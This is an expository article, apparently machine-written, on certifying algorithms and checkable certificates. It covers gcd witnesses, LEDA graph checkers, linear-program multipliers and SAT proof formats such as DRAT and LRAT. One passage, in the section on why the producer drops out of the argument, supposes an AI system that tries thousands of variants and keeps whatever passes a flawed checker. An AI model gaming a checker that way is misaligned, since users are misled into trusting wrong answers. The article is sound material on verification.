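# Certifying algorithms and checkable certificates as a template for trusting AI outputs

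## What a certificate is and what it lets a user trust

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate, or witness, which is evidence that this particular answer is correct. A short program called the checker reads the input, the answer and the certificate, and either accepts or rejects the answer. The user has to trust the checker, but not the program that found the answer. Programmers have used the idea in graph libraries, compilers, solvers for logical formulas and software that checks mathematical proofs. Researchers are now applying it to AI systems that write proofs and programs.

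Someone who gives a program an input x and gets back an answer y usually has no way of knowing whether y is right. The program may be secret, run to a million lines, or solve a problem that the user could not solve herself. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a long survey of the field, describes such a user as "at the mercy of the program" and gives examples from respected commercial software. In one, Mathematica 4.2 was asked for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, and it returned 2 without warning that no such x exists.

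A certifying program returns a pair, the answer y and a certificate w. The checker C takes the triple (x, y, w). Everything then rests on what McConnell and colleagues call the witness property:

*If C accepts (x, y, w), then y is a correct answer for x.*

They add two demands, which they deliberately leave informal. The check must be trivial to carry out, and the witness property must have a simple proof that the user can follow. Without the second demand, a program could hand over a complete log of its own computation as the "certificate". A checker could easily replay the log, but the log would show that the answer is correct only if the program is correct, which is what the user wanted to find out. Having the checker solve the problem from scratch does not help either, because the checker would then be as hard to trust as the program.

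### A worked example

Take the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. The input x is the pair 252 and 105. The program returns y = 21 and the certificate w = (−2, 5). The checker makes two tests:

- 21 divides both numbers: 252 = 21·12 and 105 = 21·5.
- The certificate combines the inputs into the answer: 252·(−2) + 105·5 = −504 + 525 = 21.

The divisibility test shows that 21 is a common divisor of 252 and 105, and the equation 21 = 5·105 − 2·252 shows that there is no larger one. If d is any common divisor, then 252 = d·m and 105 = d·n for whole numbers m and n. Substituting these into the equation gives 21 = d·(5n − 2m), so d divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21.

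The program can find the numbers −2 and 5 by running Euclid's method and then working backwards. Euclid's method repeatedly divides with remainder: 252 = 2·105 + 42, then 105 = 2·42 + 21, then 42 = 2·21. The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. Working backwards, 21 = 105 − 2·42 = 105 − 2·(252 − 2·105) = 5·105 − 2·252. The user doesn't need to know any of this. She could instead receive (3, −7), which also works because 3·252 − 7·105 = 756 − 735 = 21, or a pair that somebody guessed.

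The checker needs both tests, because dropping either would let it accept a wrong answer. If the program returns 7, the answer divides both inputs, but 252·s + 105·t equals 21·(12s + 5t), which is a multiple of 21 for all integers s and t, so no certificate for 7 exists. If the program returns 105 with the certificate (0, 1), the equation holds, but 105 does not divide 252. The answer −21 with the certificate (2, −5) passes both tests, so the checker must also require a positive answer. The lemma in McConnell and colleagues' survey requires the numbers to be nonnegative, but a programmer in a hurry could easily leave that condition out.

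The saving is slight here because Euclid's method is only a few lines long. The saving is larger when an answer is much harder to find than to check.

### Specification, soundness, completeness and trusted base

The specification is the precise statement of what counts as a correct answer. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, write it as a set ψ of pairs, where (x, y) belongs to ψ when y is a right answer for x. Defining this set takes some care even in easy cases. A sorting program must output the same items as the input, in increasing order. If the specification required only increasing order, a program that printed 1, 2, 3 for every input would satisfy it. To show that the items are the same, Namjoshi and Zuck's certificate lists each output item's place in the input, and a checker can confirm the list in a single pass.

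A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. In symbols, for all x, y and w, if C accepts (x, y, w), then (x, y) is in ψ. This is the witness property, stated as a requirement on the checker. Equivalently, if y is wrong for x, no w will make C accept (x, y, w).

Completeness is the converse of soundness: for every correct pair (x, y), there is some w that C accepts. A checker that rejected everything would be sound but useless. For the greatest common divisor, completeness follows from Bézout's identity, which guarantees that suitable multipliers always exist. The user doesn't need to know this theorem, because it guarantees only that a correct program can always supply a certificate. Namjoshi and Zuck treat soundness as essential and completeness as desirable. Without completeness, the user may have to do without some correct answers, but without soundness she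 may believe something false.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee that the answer is right. In the example, it includes the checker's code, the compiler that translated it, the processor, and the few lines of algebra about d. It also includes the specification, since the user must actually want the greatest common divisor, and the arithmetic, which must not silently overflow on large numbers. Finally, it includes the assumption that the checker works on the numbers the user typed. A faulty program could overwrite its input before the check, so McConnell and colleagues propose that the checker keep a private copy or monitor every change.

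A certificate can also depend on a promise about the input. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list, and its certificate for "not present" is a pair of neighbours with the number strictly between them. Suppose it searches for 5 in the unsorted list 3, 9, 5. It compares 5 with 9, moves left, compares 5 with 3, and reports that 5 is absent, with the neighbours 3 and 9 as its certificate. The checker accepts this certificate, but the answer is wrong. The certificate proves only that either the list is not sorted or 5 is not in it. Checking that the list is sorted would mean reading all of it, which binary search is designed to avoid.

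A certificate reduces how much a user has to trust, but never to nothing. For an optimising compiler, a 2019 talk from Nokia, *Self Certifying Compilers*, put the reduction at "a few million to a few thousand lines of code". Even a much shorter checker can contain a mistake. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) reports one in a published checker for the matching problem, which is to pair off as many members of a group as possible with nobody in two pairs. The checker did not test whether anybody was in two pairs. In his 2014 slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn, one of the field's founders, asked "Who checks the checker?" He wrote that until 2011 his answer was that checkers are so simple. Since then, his answer has been that he and his colleagues prove them correct in a proof assistant, where only the kernel, the small core that decides whether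 a proof passes, still needs to be trusted.

### How this differs from testing, verification and a second opinion

People usually trust software because it has been tested. A tester runs the program on inputs with known answers and compares the results. This can reveal errors but cannot rule them out, and McConnell and colleagues note that there may be few known answers to compare with if the program is the first of its kind or much faster than anything before it. They cite the Pentium processor that Intel sold with an incomplete lookup table in its division hardware, a fault that testing missed. When a program certifies its answers, every run is a test, including runs on inputs that nobody has tried before.

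Verification proves in advance that a program meets its specification on every input, but it takes far more work. Namjoshi and Zuck cite a proof for a single compiler step, about 1,000 lines of code, that took some 10,000 lines of proof script and more than a person-year of expert work. Making a step of the same kind produce certificates took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. However, a certificate covers only the run that has just happened, and if the checker rejects it, the user is left without an answer. That hardly matters to someone compiling a program at her desk, who can switch the optimisation off and try again, but it would matter a great deal in a braking system.

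The two methods also combine well, because there is much less to verify in the checker than in the program. As Alkassar and colleagues put it, a user with a verified checker has a formal proof that the particular answer is correct, even though nobody has proved anything about the program that produced it.

Another easy and common check is to run a second program and compare the results. Matching results are useful evidence when the programs fail independently, but often they don't, because their programmers may have read the same textbook, linked the same library or misunderstood the problem in the same way. Both programs could return 7 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105, which is 21. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong, but the user can't tell which. The second program also has to solve the whole problem again, and the user now depends on two programs that she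 cannot inspect. A checker with a sound test for certificates doesn't need to be independent of the producer or able to solve the problem.

### Why the producer drops out of the argument

Soundness holds for every possible w, regardless of where w came from. A program may have computed w carefully, found it by luck, or produced it to deceive the user, and an accepted certificate means the same in each case. McConnell and colleagues call this tamperproofness. If someone has altered the program and its output still passes the check, the user still has a correct result. Mehlhorn points out that a company can therefore keep its program secret and publish only the checker.

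If a user can check each answer, an unreliable algorithm only takes longer to give her a correct one. McConnell and colleagues consider a randomised algorithm that gives a correct answer with a valid certificate at least three times in four, and may output anything otherwise. The user runs it, checks the result, and runs it again if the checker rejects. She never accepts a wrong answer, and on average she needs at most 4/3 runs. An algorithm that succeeded one time in a hundred, independently on each attempt, would need a hundred runs on average but would be just as safe. Without a checker, she would have a hundred answers and no way to pick out the correct one.

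Certificates suit current AI systems unusually well. A large language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, its makers cannot explain in detail how it reached any of them, and on some problems it is more capable than the person asking. Nobody can yet establish that such a system is honest or competent in general, but a user can trust a particular answer without knowing this if a sound checker accepts it. The model's written reasoning is by itself closer to a log of a computation than to a certificate, and it becomes a certificate only if someone can check the steps.

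The producer still determines whether the user gets an answer at all and, where the specification admits several correct answers, which one she gets. It also affects how likely a flaw in the checker is to be exposed. An ordinary buggy program is unlikely to produce by accident the one malformed certificate that a flawed checker accepts, but a system that tries thousands of variants and keeps whatever passes may well find it. A flaw that was harmless for decades with conventional software may therefore not be harmless with an AI system, and the user can ignore the producer when judging correctness only if the checker she actually runs is sound.

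### Where the idea came from

Checking a result is much older than computing. The ninth-century mathematician Al-Khwarizmi described how to check a multiplication by casting out nines. The method reduces each factor to a single digit by repeatedly adding its digits, multiplies the two results, reduces that product the same way, and compares it with the reduced form of the claimed answer. For 252·105 = 26460, the factors reduce to 9 and 6, their product 54 reduces to 9, and 26460 also reduces to 9. The wrong answer 26461 reduces to 1, so it fails. But 26640, with two digits swapped, also reduces to 9 and passes. In the terms used above, casting out nines is complete but not sound, which is why McConnell and colleagues call it a partial check. Working Euclid's method backwards, which produced −2 and 5, gives a full certificate. Alkassar and colleagues date this technique to the seventeenth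 century.

The modern theory begins with Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checkers mostly deal with standard programs, which return only an answer. Such a checker may run the program again on other inputs to see whether its answers are consistent, and its verdict is correct with high probability. Blum and Kannan noticed that extra output could make checking easier but did not pursue the idea. Around the same time, Sullivan and Masson proposed that programs leave a "certification trail" for a checker to use.

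Mehlhorn says he did not invent the concept, but claims that in 1995 he and Stefan Näher were the first to make it the design principle of a large software library, LEDA, a collection of programs for problems on networks and in geometry. The name came later, in a January 2003 conference paper by Kratsch, McConnell and colleagues, *Certifying algorithms for recognizing interval graphs and permutation graphs*. The 2006 journal version defines a certificate as evidence that a bug in the implementation has not compromised the answer. The concern at the time was programming mistakes, with little attention to producers that might mislead on purpose. By 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms.

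According to Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), researchers in compiler design, program verification and distributed computing seem to have arrived at the same idea independently. Its extension to machine learning is recent. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2025) uses the term "certifiable machine learning" for AI systems that return verifiable certificates along with their results. Namjoshi and Zuck list as an open question how to certify a machine-learning model on a task whose specification is imprecise or incomplete.

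## Graph and optimisation algorithms that prove their answers

In 1989 Mehlhorn and Näher began work on LEDA, the Library of Efficient Data Types and Algorithms. Many of its programs deal with graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. In 1991 LEDA gained a planarity test, which decides whether a graph can be drawn on a flat sheet without edges crossing. The test followed a well-known method by Hopcroft and Tarjan that had been proved correct, but its programmers had tested their version on only a few examples. Two years later, a researcher wrote to Mehlhorn and Näher about a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, and enclosed a drawing of it with no edges crossing. McConnell and colleagues write that finding the bug took some days.

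The planarity test returned an embedding that the user could inspect when it answered "planar", but no evidence when it answered "non-planar", so a user without a drawing of her own had no grounds for doubting that answer. Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should return a proof with either answer. They corrected the planarity test, made it certifying, and from about 1995 rewrote much of the library on the same principle. Writing the checkers also exposed gaps in the programs' specifications. For example, one program for analysing a graph's connectivity relied on the unstated assumption that every vertex has at least one edge.

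*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, which Abdulaziz wrote with Mehlhorn, reports that by 2010 nobody had found an error in LEDA's graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy commercial and academic use. Large parts of the library, such as its routines for exact numbers, still had no certificates then.

### Two-colourings and odd cycles

A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured red or green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. The certificate that a graph is bipartite is such a colouring, and the checker goes through the edges once to see that each edge's ends have different colours. The certificate that a graph is not bipartite is a cycle with an odd number of edges. The colours would have to alternate along the cycle, so after an odd number of steps the starting vertex would need both colours. The checker confirms that the cycle's edges are in the graph, form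 a closed loop, and are odd in number.

A program can find these certificates with little extra work. It colours one vertex red, that vertex's neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, recording the neighbour from which it reached each vertex. If both ends of an edge get the same colour, the program traces back from each end through the recorded neighbours until the two paths meet. The two paths and that edge form an odd cycle.

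Soundness needs only the fact that two colours can't alternate around an odd cycle. The theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle gives completeness, so the user doesn't need to know it. McConnell and colleagues find that many theorems of this kind have an easy half that justifies the checker and a hard half that guarantees a certificate exists.

### Embeddings and Kuratowski subgraphs

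To certify that a graph is planar, LEDA lists each vertex's edges in counterclockwise order, without coordinates. A drawing would be a more obvious certificate, but checking quickly that no edges cross is not trivial. The checker walks along an edge, and at the next vertex it leaves by the edge listed directly after the one it arrived on. It continues until it is about to repeat its first step, then starts again with an edge and direction it has not used, until it has walked every edge once in each direction. If the lists come from a planar drawing, each closed walk follows the border of one region of the drawing, counting the outside as a region.

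Euler's formula states that a planar drawing of a connected graph with n vertices, m edges and f regions satisfies n + f = m + 2. The converse also holds. If the lists giving the order of edges around each vertex produce f closed walks, and f satisfies the formula, then the lists describe some planar drawing. The checker therefore only has to count the closed walks and test the formula.

For a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3 and a vertex 4 in the middle joined to all three, the neighbour lists are 2, 4, 3 for vertex 1; 3, 4, 1 for vertex 2; 1, 4, 2 for vertex 3; and 1, 2, 3 for vertex 4. They produce four closed walks, one around the outside and one around each inner triangle. The number of vertices plus the number of walks must equal the number of edges plus 2, and here 4 + 4 = 6 + 2. If a faulty program swapped the last two entries for vertex 4, the three inner walks would merge into a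 single walk of nine steps. The checker would then count only two walks and reject the lists, because 4 + 2 is not 8.

The certificate for a non-planar graph is a Kuratowski subgraph, a copy within the graph of either K5 (five vertices, each joined to every other) or K3,3 (two groups of three vertices, with every vertex joined to all of the opposite group). The copy's edges may be paths through extra vertices. Euler's formula implies that neither K5 nor K3,3 is planar. K5 has 5 vertices and 10 edges, so a planar drawing would need 7 regions. Each region has at least three edges on its border and each edge borders at most two regions, so 10 edges allow at most 6 regions. K3,3 would need 5 regions, but its cycles have at least four edges, so its 9 edges allow at most 4.

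For K5, the checker receives ten paths and confirms that they run along edges of the input graph, join each pair of the five main vertices, and meet only at those vertices. The checks for K5 and K3,3 together take 95 lines, making them the longest checker in LEDA. The embedding checker takes 35 lines, and the planarity program itself takes 900.

### Matchings and odd-set covers

A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices, and a maximum matching is one with as many edges as possible. Finding one in a general graph takes a complicated algorithm, which Edmonds published in 1965. Showing that a given matching is as large as possible takes only a whole-number label on each vertex. Every edge must either have an end labelled 1 or join two vertices with the same label of 2 or more. McConnell and colleagues call such a labelling an odd-set cover. If nᵢ is the number of vertices labelled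 i, then no matching M can have more edges than

|M| ≤ n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each matching edge with an end labelled 1 uses up one of the n₁ vertices, and each matching edge inside another group uses up two of that group's vertices.

Given a graph of two separate triangles, a program returns a matching with one edge from each. Two of the six vertices remain unmatched, so a user might wonder whether a matching of three edges exists. The program labels the corners of one triangle 2 and the corners of the other 3. Each triangle is an odd set that can contain at most ⌊3/2⌋ = 1 matching edge, so no matching has more than 1 + 1 = 2 edges. Labelling all six vertices 2 would also be legal, but the bound would then be ⌊6/2⌋ = 3, which would not prove that two edges is the maximum.

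A complete checker, as Mehlhorn's 2014 slides describe it, makes four tests:

- every edge of the claimed matching belongs to the graph;
- no two of them share a vertex;
- the labels are legal;
- the bound equals the number of edges in the matching.

LEDA's checker was 26 lines long, against 280 for the program. Abdulaziz and his co-authors point out that, besides missing the test for shared vertices discussed in the previous section, the code never checked whether the claimed edges belonged to the graph. Without the test for shared vertices, the old checker would have accepted all six edges of the two triangles as a matching if every vertex was labelled 1. Each edge would have an end labelled 1, and the bound of 6 would equal the number of edges listed, but the answer would be three times too large.

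### Multipliers for linear programs

A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. Suppose a program has to maximise x + y, where x and y are not negative and

x + 2y ≤ 4  
3x + y ≤ 6.

It returns x = 1.6 and y = 1.2, with the value 2.8. Substituting these numbers shows that they satisfy both constraints, so 2.8 is attainable. To show that nothing larger is, the program returns a multiplier for each constraint, 2/5 and 1/5. Multiplying the constraints by them gives

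(2/5)x + (4/5)y ≤ 8/5  
(3/5)x + (1/5)y ≤ 6/5,

and adding the two lines gives x + y ≤ 14/5 = 2.8.

The general check works in the same way. The multipliers must not be negative, because a negative number would reverse an inequality. The combined constraint must have at least as large a coefficient on each variable as the sum being maximised, and its right-hand side must equal the claimed value. The multipliers 1 and 0 pass the first two tests and give x + y ≤ x + 2y ≤ 4, which is true but doesn't show that 2.8 is optimal. The check is complete because, by the strong duality theorem, multipliers that pass all three tests exist whenever a linear program has an optimum.

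Multipliers can also show that a set of linear equations has no solution. The Mathematica example from the previous section asked for an x equal to both 1 and 2. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0 = 1, so a program could have proved that no such x exists by returning the multipliers −1 and 1.

Solvers such as CPLEX round their numbers, so the primal and dual objective values rarely agree exactly. But a solver also reports a basis, which identifies the constraints and variables that determine the optimum. A checker can then solve the few equations these define in exact fractions, so only the proof needs slow, exact arithmetic.

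Problems with whole-number choices are harder, because the bound from a linear program may fall short of the best whole-number solution. McConnell and colleagues give an example with six cities, where the shortest round trip costs 10. A linear program that can use half an edge finds a cost of 9, so its multipliers prove only that no trip costs less than 9. Splitting the trips into those that use a particular edge and those that don't gives a lower bound of 10 for each group, which proves that 10 is optimal. Applegate and colleagues certified an optimal tour through 85,900 cities by this kind of splitting. Oertel's thesis on certifying solvers extends certification to several kinds of optimisation software that had seemed too difficult to certify. It uses pseudo-Boolean reasoning, which works with inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1.

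### When the input breaks a promise

Many programs have a precondition that the user is supposed to make sure the input meets. McConnell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of certifying algorithm by what happens when the input doesn't meet it.

A **strongly certifying** algorithm halts on every input and proves either that the input violates the precondition or that the answer is correct, and the user knows which. One example colours the vertices of a planar graph with five colours so that neighbours always differ. If it receives a non-planar graph, it either finds such a colouring anyway, as it does for K5, or returns a proof that the graph is not planar.

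An ordinary **certifying** algorithm also always halts, but its certificate may prove only that either the input was invalid or the output is correct. Binary search is the standard example, since its certificate for "not present" doesn't show whether the list was sorted.

A **weakly certifying** algorithm may run forever if its input breaks a promise the user made about it. Suppose a user promises that some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true, and a program tries random assignments until it finds one. The assignment it returns is easy to check, but if none exists, the program never stops.

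The distinction disappears if every input is legal. Otherwise it can matter a lot, because some tasks have a weakly certifying algorithm but not an ordinary one. One such task is to run a given program s on a given input x, with the promise that s will eventually halt. Simulating s gives a weakly certifying algorithm, but an ordinary certifying algorithm H would have to halt even when s does not. If H existed, we could write a program P that takes a program text s, runs H on s with s itself as the input, and outputs something different from H's answer. P always halts, because H does. When P runs on its own text p, it halts, so H must return P's true output. But P outputs something different from H's answer, so H cannot exist.

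### Can every program certify its answers?

McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program has a weakly certifying counterpart that is slower by at most a constant factor. If every input is legal, the counterpart is strongly certifying. The theorem requires that the programming language have a precise mathematical definition and that there be a proof, in some formal system, that the program meets its specification.

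The construction's certificate consists of the program's text, a proof that the program is correct, and a complete record of its run on this input. The checker verifies the proof and replays the run. The record alone is the kind of log that the previous section ruled out as a certificate, but together with the proof it establishes that the answer is right.

This construction is of little practical use, as McConnell and colleagues admit, because people turn to certificates mainly when they can't formally prove the program correct. The checker also has to repeat the whole computation, and the owner can no longer keep the program secret. Several of their colleagues thought the theorem ought to be false and suggested limiting the length of certificates and the time for checking them. McConnell and colleagues reject these limits because they would exclude problems for which certificates already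 work well. In his 2014 slides, Mehlhorn still believed that the opposite of the theorem should be true, but every formalisation he tried led him back to the theorem.

The restriction to deterministic programs is there because some fast randomised programs are occasionally wrong and give no sign of it, and nobody knows how to turn every such program into one that is never wrong and about as fast on average. An equally fast certifying version with an ordinary checker would achieve this, because the user could rerun it until the checker accepted.

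### Certificates that needed new algorithms

The theorem leaves open whether a natural certificate exists that a program can find quickly. For bipartiteness, matchings and network flows, the best known algorithms already produce one, and checking it takes almost no time by comparison. Certifying planarity tests took more work. Fast algorithms for finding Kuratowski subgraphs existed in 1993, but Mehlhorn and Näher found them too complicated to implement. They started with a simple method that deletes each edge in turn and restores it if the remaining graph is planar. Its running time is quadratic in the graph's size, while the plain test's is linear. They later devised a fast method, and McConnell and colleagues estimated that certification still takes between two and ten times as long as the plain test.

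Finding a fast certifying algorithm took much longer for 3-connectivity. A graph is 3-connected if it stays connected after any two vertices are removed, a property that matters for the reliability of communication networks. Fast tests had existed since 1973, but they are intricate, and in 2000 Gutwenger and Mutzel found that one of them wrongly declared some graphs 3-connected. A "no" is easy to certify by naming two vertices whose removal disconnects the graph, but a "yes" is much harder because checking every pair of vertices would take far too long.

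One certificate that a graph is 3-connected is a sequence of edge contractions, each of which merges the two ends of an edge into one vertex. If both ends have at least three neighbours and the graph is 3-connected after the merger, then it was 3-connected before. A sequence of such contractions that ends in four vertices all joined to each other, which is a 3-connected graph, therefore proves that the original graph is 3-connected. In 2010 the best methods for finding a sequence took time proportional to the square of the number of vertices, and McConnell and colleagues listed finding a faster method among their favourite open problems.

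Schmidt's *Certifying 3-Connectivity in Linear Time* gives an algorithm that proves a graph is 3-connected by rebuilding it. The algorithm starts from a small piece of the graph and adds paths one at a time, under rules that preserve 3-connectivity, until it has the whole graph. The sequence of paths is the certificate, and both finding and checking it take time proportional to the number of edges. Schmidt also reports that his program is faster than Hopcroft and Tarjan's test on graphs that are not 3-connected, even though it also produces a certificate.

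Other tasks cannot be checked with little computation. A priority queue stores items and returns the smallest on request. McConnell and colleagues prove that any checker that catches each wrong answer immediately, using only comparisons between items, needs at least about (1/5)·n·log n comparisons for n items. Sorting the items takes the same order of comparisons.

### Proving the checkers correct

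Mehlhorn and Harald Ganzinger tried to verify LEDA's checkers formally in about 2000 and failed. Mehlhorn succeeded with new colleagues between 2011 and 2014. According to Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, they had to prove the witness property, a mathematical statement that does not involve the checker's code. They also had to prove that the code always halts on legal input and accepts exactly the triples that have the required property.

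Shortest paths show how a reasonable set of checks can accept a wrong answer. The program returns the distance from the starting vertex to every other vertex and, for each vertex it can reach, the last edge of a shortest route. The checker tests that the starting distance is 0, that no edge gives a shorter route, and that each vertex's distance equals that of the previous vertex plus the length of the last edge. These tests suffice if all lengths are positive. But suppose an edge of length 1 leads from the start to u, and edges of length 0 run both ways between u and v. A program could claim that u and v are both at distance 0, with each as the other's previous vertex. This answer passes every test, although the true distance is 1. The certificate must therefore also number the vertices so that the numbers increase along each route, which rules out this circular justification.

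In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), Alkassar, Böhme, Mehlhorn and Rizkallah verified checkers for connectivity, shortest paths and matchings. They proved the mathematics in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and the code in VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, so users had to trust both tools. In *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl*, Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn moved the whole proof into Isabelle/HOL and added a checker for non-planarity. That proof relied on basic graph theory that Noschinski was formalising in Isabelle at the same time. Rizkallah then redid the shortest-path checker in the same way. The checker and its verification took about 450 lines, and she judged the effort comparable to, if not smaller than, that of using two tools.

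For these proofs, the researchers translated LEDA's C++ checkers by hand into C or into Simpl, a simple programming language defined inside Isabelle. They verified the translations rather than the C++ code that LEDA's users run. That code could therefore still contain mistakes, although this work did reveal the gap in the matching checker.

The group also considered verifying LEDA's matching program itself, which has 330 lines and a description and correctness proof of more than 20 pages. Based on the work on the checkers, they estimated that this would take several person-years, and gave up. About a decade later, Abdulaziz set out to verify Edmonds's algorithm in Isabelle/HOL, and described the proof as largely finished. The proof covers a formal version of the algorithm, so anyone who runs LEDA's C++ program still depends on the checker.

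## Proofs that no solution exists: certificates from SAT solvers

A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables are each true or false and decides whether any choice of values makes the formula true. Engineers use solvers to check hardware and software by writing a formula that can be made true only if the design can reach a forbidden state, so they hope for the answer "unsatisfiable". Mathematicians use solvers on problems that can be reduced to a finite but enormous number of cases.

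The answer "satisfiable" is easy to certify, because the solver can print the values it found and a short program can check that they satisfy the formula. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026), a SAT solver split the whole numbers from 1 to 207 into five classes so that no class contains two different numbers together with their sum. The best result from 2012 had reached 196. To verify the split, a program checks that every number is in exactly one class and that, for each of the 10,609 pairs of different numbers that add up to at most 207, the two numbers and their sum are not all in the same class.

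"Unsatisfiable" means that no choice of values satisfies the formula, so no single example can certify it. If a bug made the solver skip part of the search, its output would be the same. The certificate has to be an argument, which SAT researchers usually call a proof.

### Clauses and unit propagation

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or ¬x. A clause joins literals with "or", and a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. The empty clause contains no literals, so no assignment makes it true. A certificate is a list of new clauses that ends with the empty clause, where each clause is justified by the clauses before it.

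The justification relies on unit propagation. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true. Setting it to true may force a literal in another clause, and the process repeats until no more literals are forced or every literal in some clause is false, which is a conflict.

A checker tests whether a new clause follows from a formula by assuming that all the clause's literals are false and applying unit propagation. If this produces a conflict, the literals can't all be false when the formula is true, so the clause follows. This test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP. It can miss a clause that does follow, and the certificate then has to supply intermediate clauses.

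As part of its normal search, a modern solver guesses values for some variables and propagates the consequences. When it reaches a conflict, it works out which combination of values caused the conflict and "learns" a clause that rules out that combination. Unit propagation can always confirm a clause learned in this way, so, according to *DRAT Proofs of Unsatisfiability for SAT Modulo Monotonic Theories* (2024), a solver can write a certificate essentially by logging the clauses it learns. Older formats instead recorded how the solver derived each clause from earlier ones. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* explains that the organisers stopped accepting these formats because the proofs were too complicated to produce and too large to store.

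A certificate can also delete clauses, which keeps the list short and saves memory and time. Removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so the checker doesn't need to test deletions. The DRUP format combines RUP steps with deletions.

### The RAT rule

Some solving techniques add clauses that don't follow from the formula. If a problem divides numbers into two interchangeable classes, for example, a solver may add a clause that puts 2520 in the first class. Swapping the classes turns any solution with 2520 in the second class into one with 2520 in the first, so the added clause preserves satisfiability. If the solver then derives a contradiction, the original formula has no solution.

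The RAT rule (resolution asymmetric tautology) allows steps of this kind. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) defines a clause C as having the RAT property if C contains a literal l, called the pivot, such that for every clause D containing ¬l, combining C with the rest of D gives a clause that passes the RUP test.

Suppose an assignment makes the formula true but C false. Changing the value of the pivot makes l true, and therefore C true. The only clauses this change could make false are those containing ¬l. For any such clause D, the RUP test shows that the original assignment makes C or the rest of D true. Since it makes C false, some literal in the rest of D is true. The change doesn't affect that literal, so D is still true.

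If a formula's only clause is a ∨ b, the RAT rule allows a certificate to add the clause a, because no clause contains ¬a. The formula doesn't imply a, since b alone could be true, but it is still satisfiable after a is added. DRAT combines the RAT rule with clause deletion. Every clause that passes the RUP test, except the empty clause, also has the RAT property.

Deleting a clause that contains ¬l may give C the RAT property, because the checker then has one fewer clause to test. Heule's checker, DRAT-trim, ignores deletions of one-literal clauses for speed. Heule notes that this can make a valid proof invalid or the reverse, so the program prints a warning.

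### Hints, and a refutation in two steps

A DRAT certificate is easy to write because it lists only the clauses, and the checker has to search for the ones that propagate. According to *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016), confirming a single added clause may take thousands of propagations, and searching the formula for each one would be very slow. Clever data structures speed up the search, but they also make the checker more complicated and so harder to trust.

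The format LRAT, which Cruz-Filipe and colleagues introduced, numbers the clauses and adds hints. The hints name the clauses that propagate, in order, and the last one named is the clause that becomes false. Take this formula:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each clause rules out one of the four possible assignments, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The LRAT certificate has two steps:

- Step 5 adds the clause x, with hints 1, 2.
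- Step 6 adds the empty clause, with hints 5, 3, 4.

To check step 5, the checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false, so x must be true. The empty clause in step 6 has no literals to assume false, so the checker starts with clause 5, which forces x to be true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false.

In the file, 1 stands for x and 2 for y, and the two steps are the lines `5 1 0 1 2 0` and `6 0 5 3 4 0`. The first number labels the new clause, the first 0 ends its literals, and the last 0 ends the hints.

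The checker follows the hints without searching. If a solver left out hint 4, the checker would reach the end of the list without a conflict and reject the step, even though the claim is true. If clause 4 were missing from the formula, x and y could both be true, and no hints would produce a valid refutation.

Solvers can keep writing DRAT, because DRAT-trim can read a DRAT proof, search for the propagating clauses and write an LRAT proof. A small checker then checks the LRAT proof against the original formula. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that DRAT-trim therefore doesn't need to be correct. It might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, which would do no harm.

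The small checker is simple enough for researchers to prove it correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did this in two proof assistants, Coq (now called Rocq) and ACL2. On a proof that adds 68,667 clauses, the Coq checker took 8 minutes 25 seconds and the ACL2 checker less than 9 seconds. Several verified checkers now exist. One of them, cake_lpr, is verified down to the machine code the processor runs.

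### Proofs measured in terabytes

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7824 can be split into two classes so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², but that the numbers from 1 to 7825 cannot. A computer can check the split in a second. To prove that no split exists up to 7825, they divided the problem into a million cases, each of which fixes the classes of some numbers, and ran a solver on each. The certificate shows that if the original formula has a solution, so does the simplified one given to the solver. It also refutes every case and proves that the cases cover all possibilities.

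Solving took about 35,000 CPU hours (hours of work by one processor core) and checking about 16,000. The proof was almost 200 terabytes, too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published 68 gigabytes of case descriptions from which anyone could regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the link to that archive was dead by August 2026.

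The original check used DRAT-trim, which is not verified. Later in 2016, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* repeated the check with a verified checker and an earlier hint format. Solving took 508 CPU days, adding the hints took 871, and checking took 2,608. The hints increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes. The format had no RAT rule, so the checker couldn't confirm the step that simplified the formula. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later checked the proof of that step, which has 68,667 added clauses, in LRAT.

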